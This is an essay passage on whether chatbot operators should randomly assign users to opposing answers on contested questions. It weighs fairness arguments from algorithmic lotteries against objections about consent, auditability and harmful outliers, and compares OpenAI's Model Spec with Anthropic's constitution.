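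Suppose four employers each make offers to 25 of the same 100 equally qualified applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no offer. If each employer holds its own lottery with equal chances, an applicant gets no offer with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The employers make 100 offers in either case, but the lotteries spread them among about 68 people on average instead of 25.

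Jain and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where candidates had claims of different strengths. Each decision-maker selected a quarter of the candidates, giving half the places to those with the strongest claims and drawing the rest by lot from those just behind them. With normally distributed claims, this lowered expected utility, which measures how likely the selected people are to prove suitable, by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected fell by more than 20%.

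They also argue that strict rankings overstate how much an algorithm knows. To test this, they used Swiss data on unemployed people and supposed that a program aimed to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a prediction model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place in the program, and the others entered a lottery with chances based on how many versions had ranked them there.

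With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places, and the share of selected people who stayed unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Some of the apparent loss from a lottery may therefore be smaller than the error in the ranking. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that it would be very unfair if someone with a weak claim won against someone with a very strong one. Jain and colleagues accept that some claims are too far apart for a lottery, so they propose drawing only among claims near the cutoff.

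### Why the argument carries over only in part

A hospital with one kidney has to leave one of two patients without it. A model can give P to one user and Q to another, so giving one user their favorite answer doesn't stop anyone else from getting theirs. A kidney lottery also wastes nothing, because whoever wins the kidney wants it. But when a model draws between P and Q without regard to group, half the people who receive each answer wanted the other one.

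Jain and colleagues don't extend their argument for lotteries to criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant separately, not in comparison with others. A user's claim to a good answer is more like a defendant's claim to a fair trial than a patient's claim to a kidney, because the quality of one user's answer doesn't depend on what anyone else deserves.

Answers can be scarce in special cases, such as when two groups must share one public text. Choosing one group's preferred version then rules out the other's, just as giving a kidney to one patient denies it to another. If the text can't cover both views and no compromise is acceptable, there is a strong case that a lottery is fair. In ordinary conversations, the problem is that the operator lacks information about the user, which it can often get by asking.

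The concern about people losing everywhere applies more directly. If every major chatbot always answered P, members of B wouldn't find their preferred answer on any of them. If four chatbots each chose P or Q independently with equal probability, a user who tried them all would have only a 1 in 16 chance of never seeing Q. If all four set out both positions, every user would see Q. Deterministic answers from different companies could also give users a choice, as long as the companies didn't all favor the same side.

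The argument about uncertainty also applies here. When a model guesses users' preferences from how they write, a small amount of randomness keeps it from making the same mistake about the same people every time. But the operator could also tell users what the model has assumed and let them correct it, whereas patients and job applicants often can't correct what has been assumed about them.

### Opposite answers to the same question

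Even if the premises are true in some case, people may object to how a lottery treats individuals. Suppose two siblings caring for a dying parent separately ask the same chatbot whether assisted dying is morally acceptable, and it tells one yes and the other no. They can complain that the operator treated two people in the same situation differently.

A defender would reply that the operator treated the siblings alike by giving them the same odds. This is a good argument when two people have equal claims to one kidney, because any decision has to treat them differently. It's much weaker here, since the operator could have given both siblings a response that explained the disagreement. Most people wouldn't care if a friend got a different film suggestion, and many would prefer it.

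The defender could add that human advisers vary too. Jain and colleagues cite research finding that judges disagree with each other about the same case and with their own past judgments about similar ones. Jain and colleagues don't consider this inconsistency a substitute for a designed lottery, because human bias can concentrate bad outcomes on marginalized groups, whereas a designer can choose a lottery's odds. This favors the operator's lottery over careless inconsistency. But a user who asks one chatbot twice has less reason to expect different answers than a patient who consults two doctors.

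Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from arbitrary variation. Jain and colleagues report that these researchers recommend changing the training to reduce disagreement, or making no prediction, when equally accurate models disagree about a person. A similar approach to contested questions would replace the lottery with an Overton reply, in which the model says that reasonable people disagree.

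### Consent and notice

Users of an ordinary chatbot haven't agreed to a lottery, and some people object to random assignment even between acceptable options. An operator can partly address this by disclosing the practice, but a general statement in the terms of service would hardly be enough, because few users would connect it with the reply they receive. Reif and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing a single response led people to trust a model too much, while seeing several helped them understand that its output involves chance.

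Disclosing the lottery in the reply itself would work, but it would change what the lottery does. If a chatbot says it picked a film at random from two good ones, the user can take the suggestion or ask for the other. If it says it chose at random to argue for legalizing assisted dying, a sensible user will ask for the arguments against. The model then gives both sides in two replies instead of one. A lottery over moral or political answers therefore either depends on users not knowing about it or becomes a clumsy form of Overton pluralism.

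Operators may also have promised to disclose such practices. CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, hosts a copy of OpenAI's rules for its models. In that copy, OpenAI commits to being transparent about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior" and promises further transparency when it adapts that behavior in significant ways. Randomly assigning users to opposing political answers would surely count as significant.

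### Reproducing and auditing answers

A user who receives a bad partisan answer may be unable to get it again. One partisan reply is enough to disprove a company's claim that its chatbot always sets out both sides of a question, but no single reply can show whether the chatbot takes each side half the time. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another.

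Auditors can test the odds, but they need many samples. Suppose the true chance of P is 60% when the operator says it's 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, auditors need about 200 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true chance is 51%, they need nearly 20,000. They would also have to repeat the test for different questions and wordings, and for accounts that resemble different kinds of users.

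Better tools can make some of this work easier. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a system that merges many outputs into a single graph with a branch wherever they differ. In their tests, people compared the diversity of two sets of outputs more accurately with the graph than with a list, but they did better with the list when they had to find specific differences.

The operator can also store the prompt, random seed and model version for each reply, which usually lets it reproduce the reply later. This answers most of the objection for an auditor with access to the records, but a user or journalist outside the company would have to trust the records. A fixed policy is easier for outsiders to check, which matters a lot when the company could gain from favoring one side.

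### Harm from unlikely outputs

Sampling can occasionally produce a seriously harmful reply. People interviewed by Reif and colleagues described outliers as rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety. Sorensen and colleagues consider randomness undesirable when developers need to control a model's behavior tightly.

This objection applies to sampling freely from a model, but not to every lottery. An operator could approve two replies in advance and toss a coin between them, so that the model never writes a third. When approving each text isn't practical, a floor on every response offers similar protection. The objection becomes stronger as lotteries include more views, because each view needs its own checks and the replies favored by the smallest groups will have been tested least.

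Randomizing across users also gives a small group's favorite answer mostly to people outside the group. If a group makes up 1% of users and the lottery gives its favorite answer a 1% chance, about 10,000 of every million users get that answer, and only about 100 of them belong to the group. This matters little if the answer is harmless, but if it's dangerous, nearly everyone it endangers never wanted it.

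### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, organized around values such as faithfulness to human intent, honesty and human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

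Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example close to the contested moral question. In that example, if a user who has described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a US Supreme Court decision, the model should give both sides' arguments unless the user has explicitly asked for a partisan view. This supports the premise that an operator shouldn't always act on what it knows about a user's group. It doesn't support a lottery, because the recommended reply covers both sides every time instead of choosing one at random.

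The rule for personal choices is different. According to Infobae, a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them. The same approach would suit choosing a film. OpenAI therefore roughly distinguishes matters of taste, where the model may personalize openly, from politics, where the user must explicitly ask for it.

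Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version in which OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." He mainly criticizes the new version because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The Supreme Court example has this weakness because it lets the model present both sides. A model that had to give a one-word answer would need more guidance.

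Earlier updates are relevant to the other requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question's assumption that vaccines cause autism. In another revision, OpenAI endorsed "intellectual freedom," the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. A refusal that depends on a coin toss is arbitrary, though the company could still choose to refuse a borderline request every time.

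These rules describe OpenAI's aims, and its models don't always follow them. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. A rule that every reply should be objective is easier to test this way than a rule about the odds of a partisan reply.

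Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability" compared with clear rules, but Anthropic accepts this tradeoff because judgment can adapt to situations that no rule anticipated. Anthropic prefers firm rules when errors are severe enough to make predictability critical, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

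Anthropic says that relying on judgment makes a model's answers less predictable and harder to evaluate, but lets the model adapt to the user's situation. A lottery has the same drawbacks without that benefit. Variation in Claude's answers would fit Anthropic's reasoning better if it came from differences between the users or their circumstances.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair and trustworthy, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's standard is to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth." A model that picked between partisan answers by an even lottery could meet that standard over thousands of replies while violating it in each one. This would be a poor way to earn trust on both sides, because users judge a model by the replies they receive, and half of those who asked a contested question would get an answer favoring the other side.
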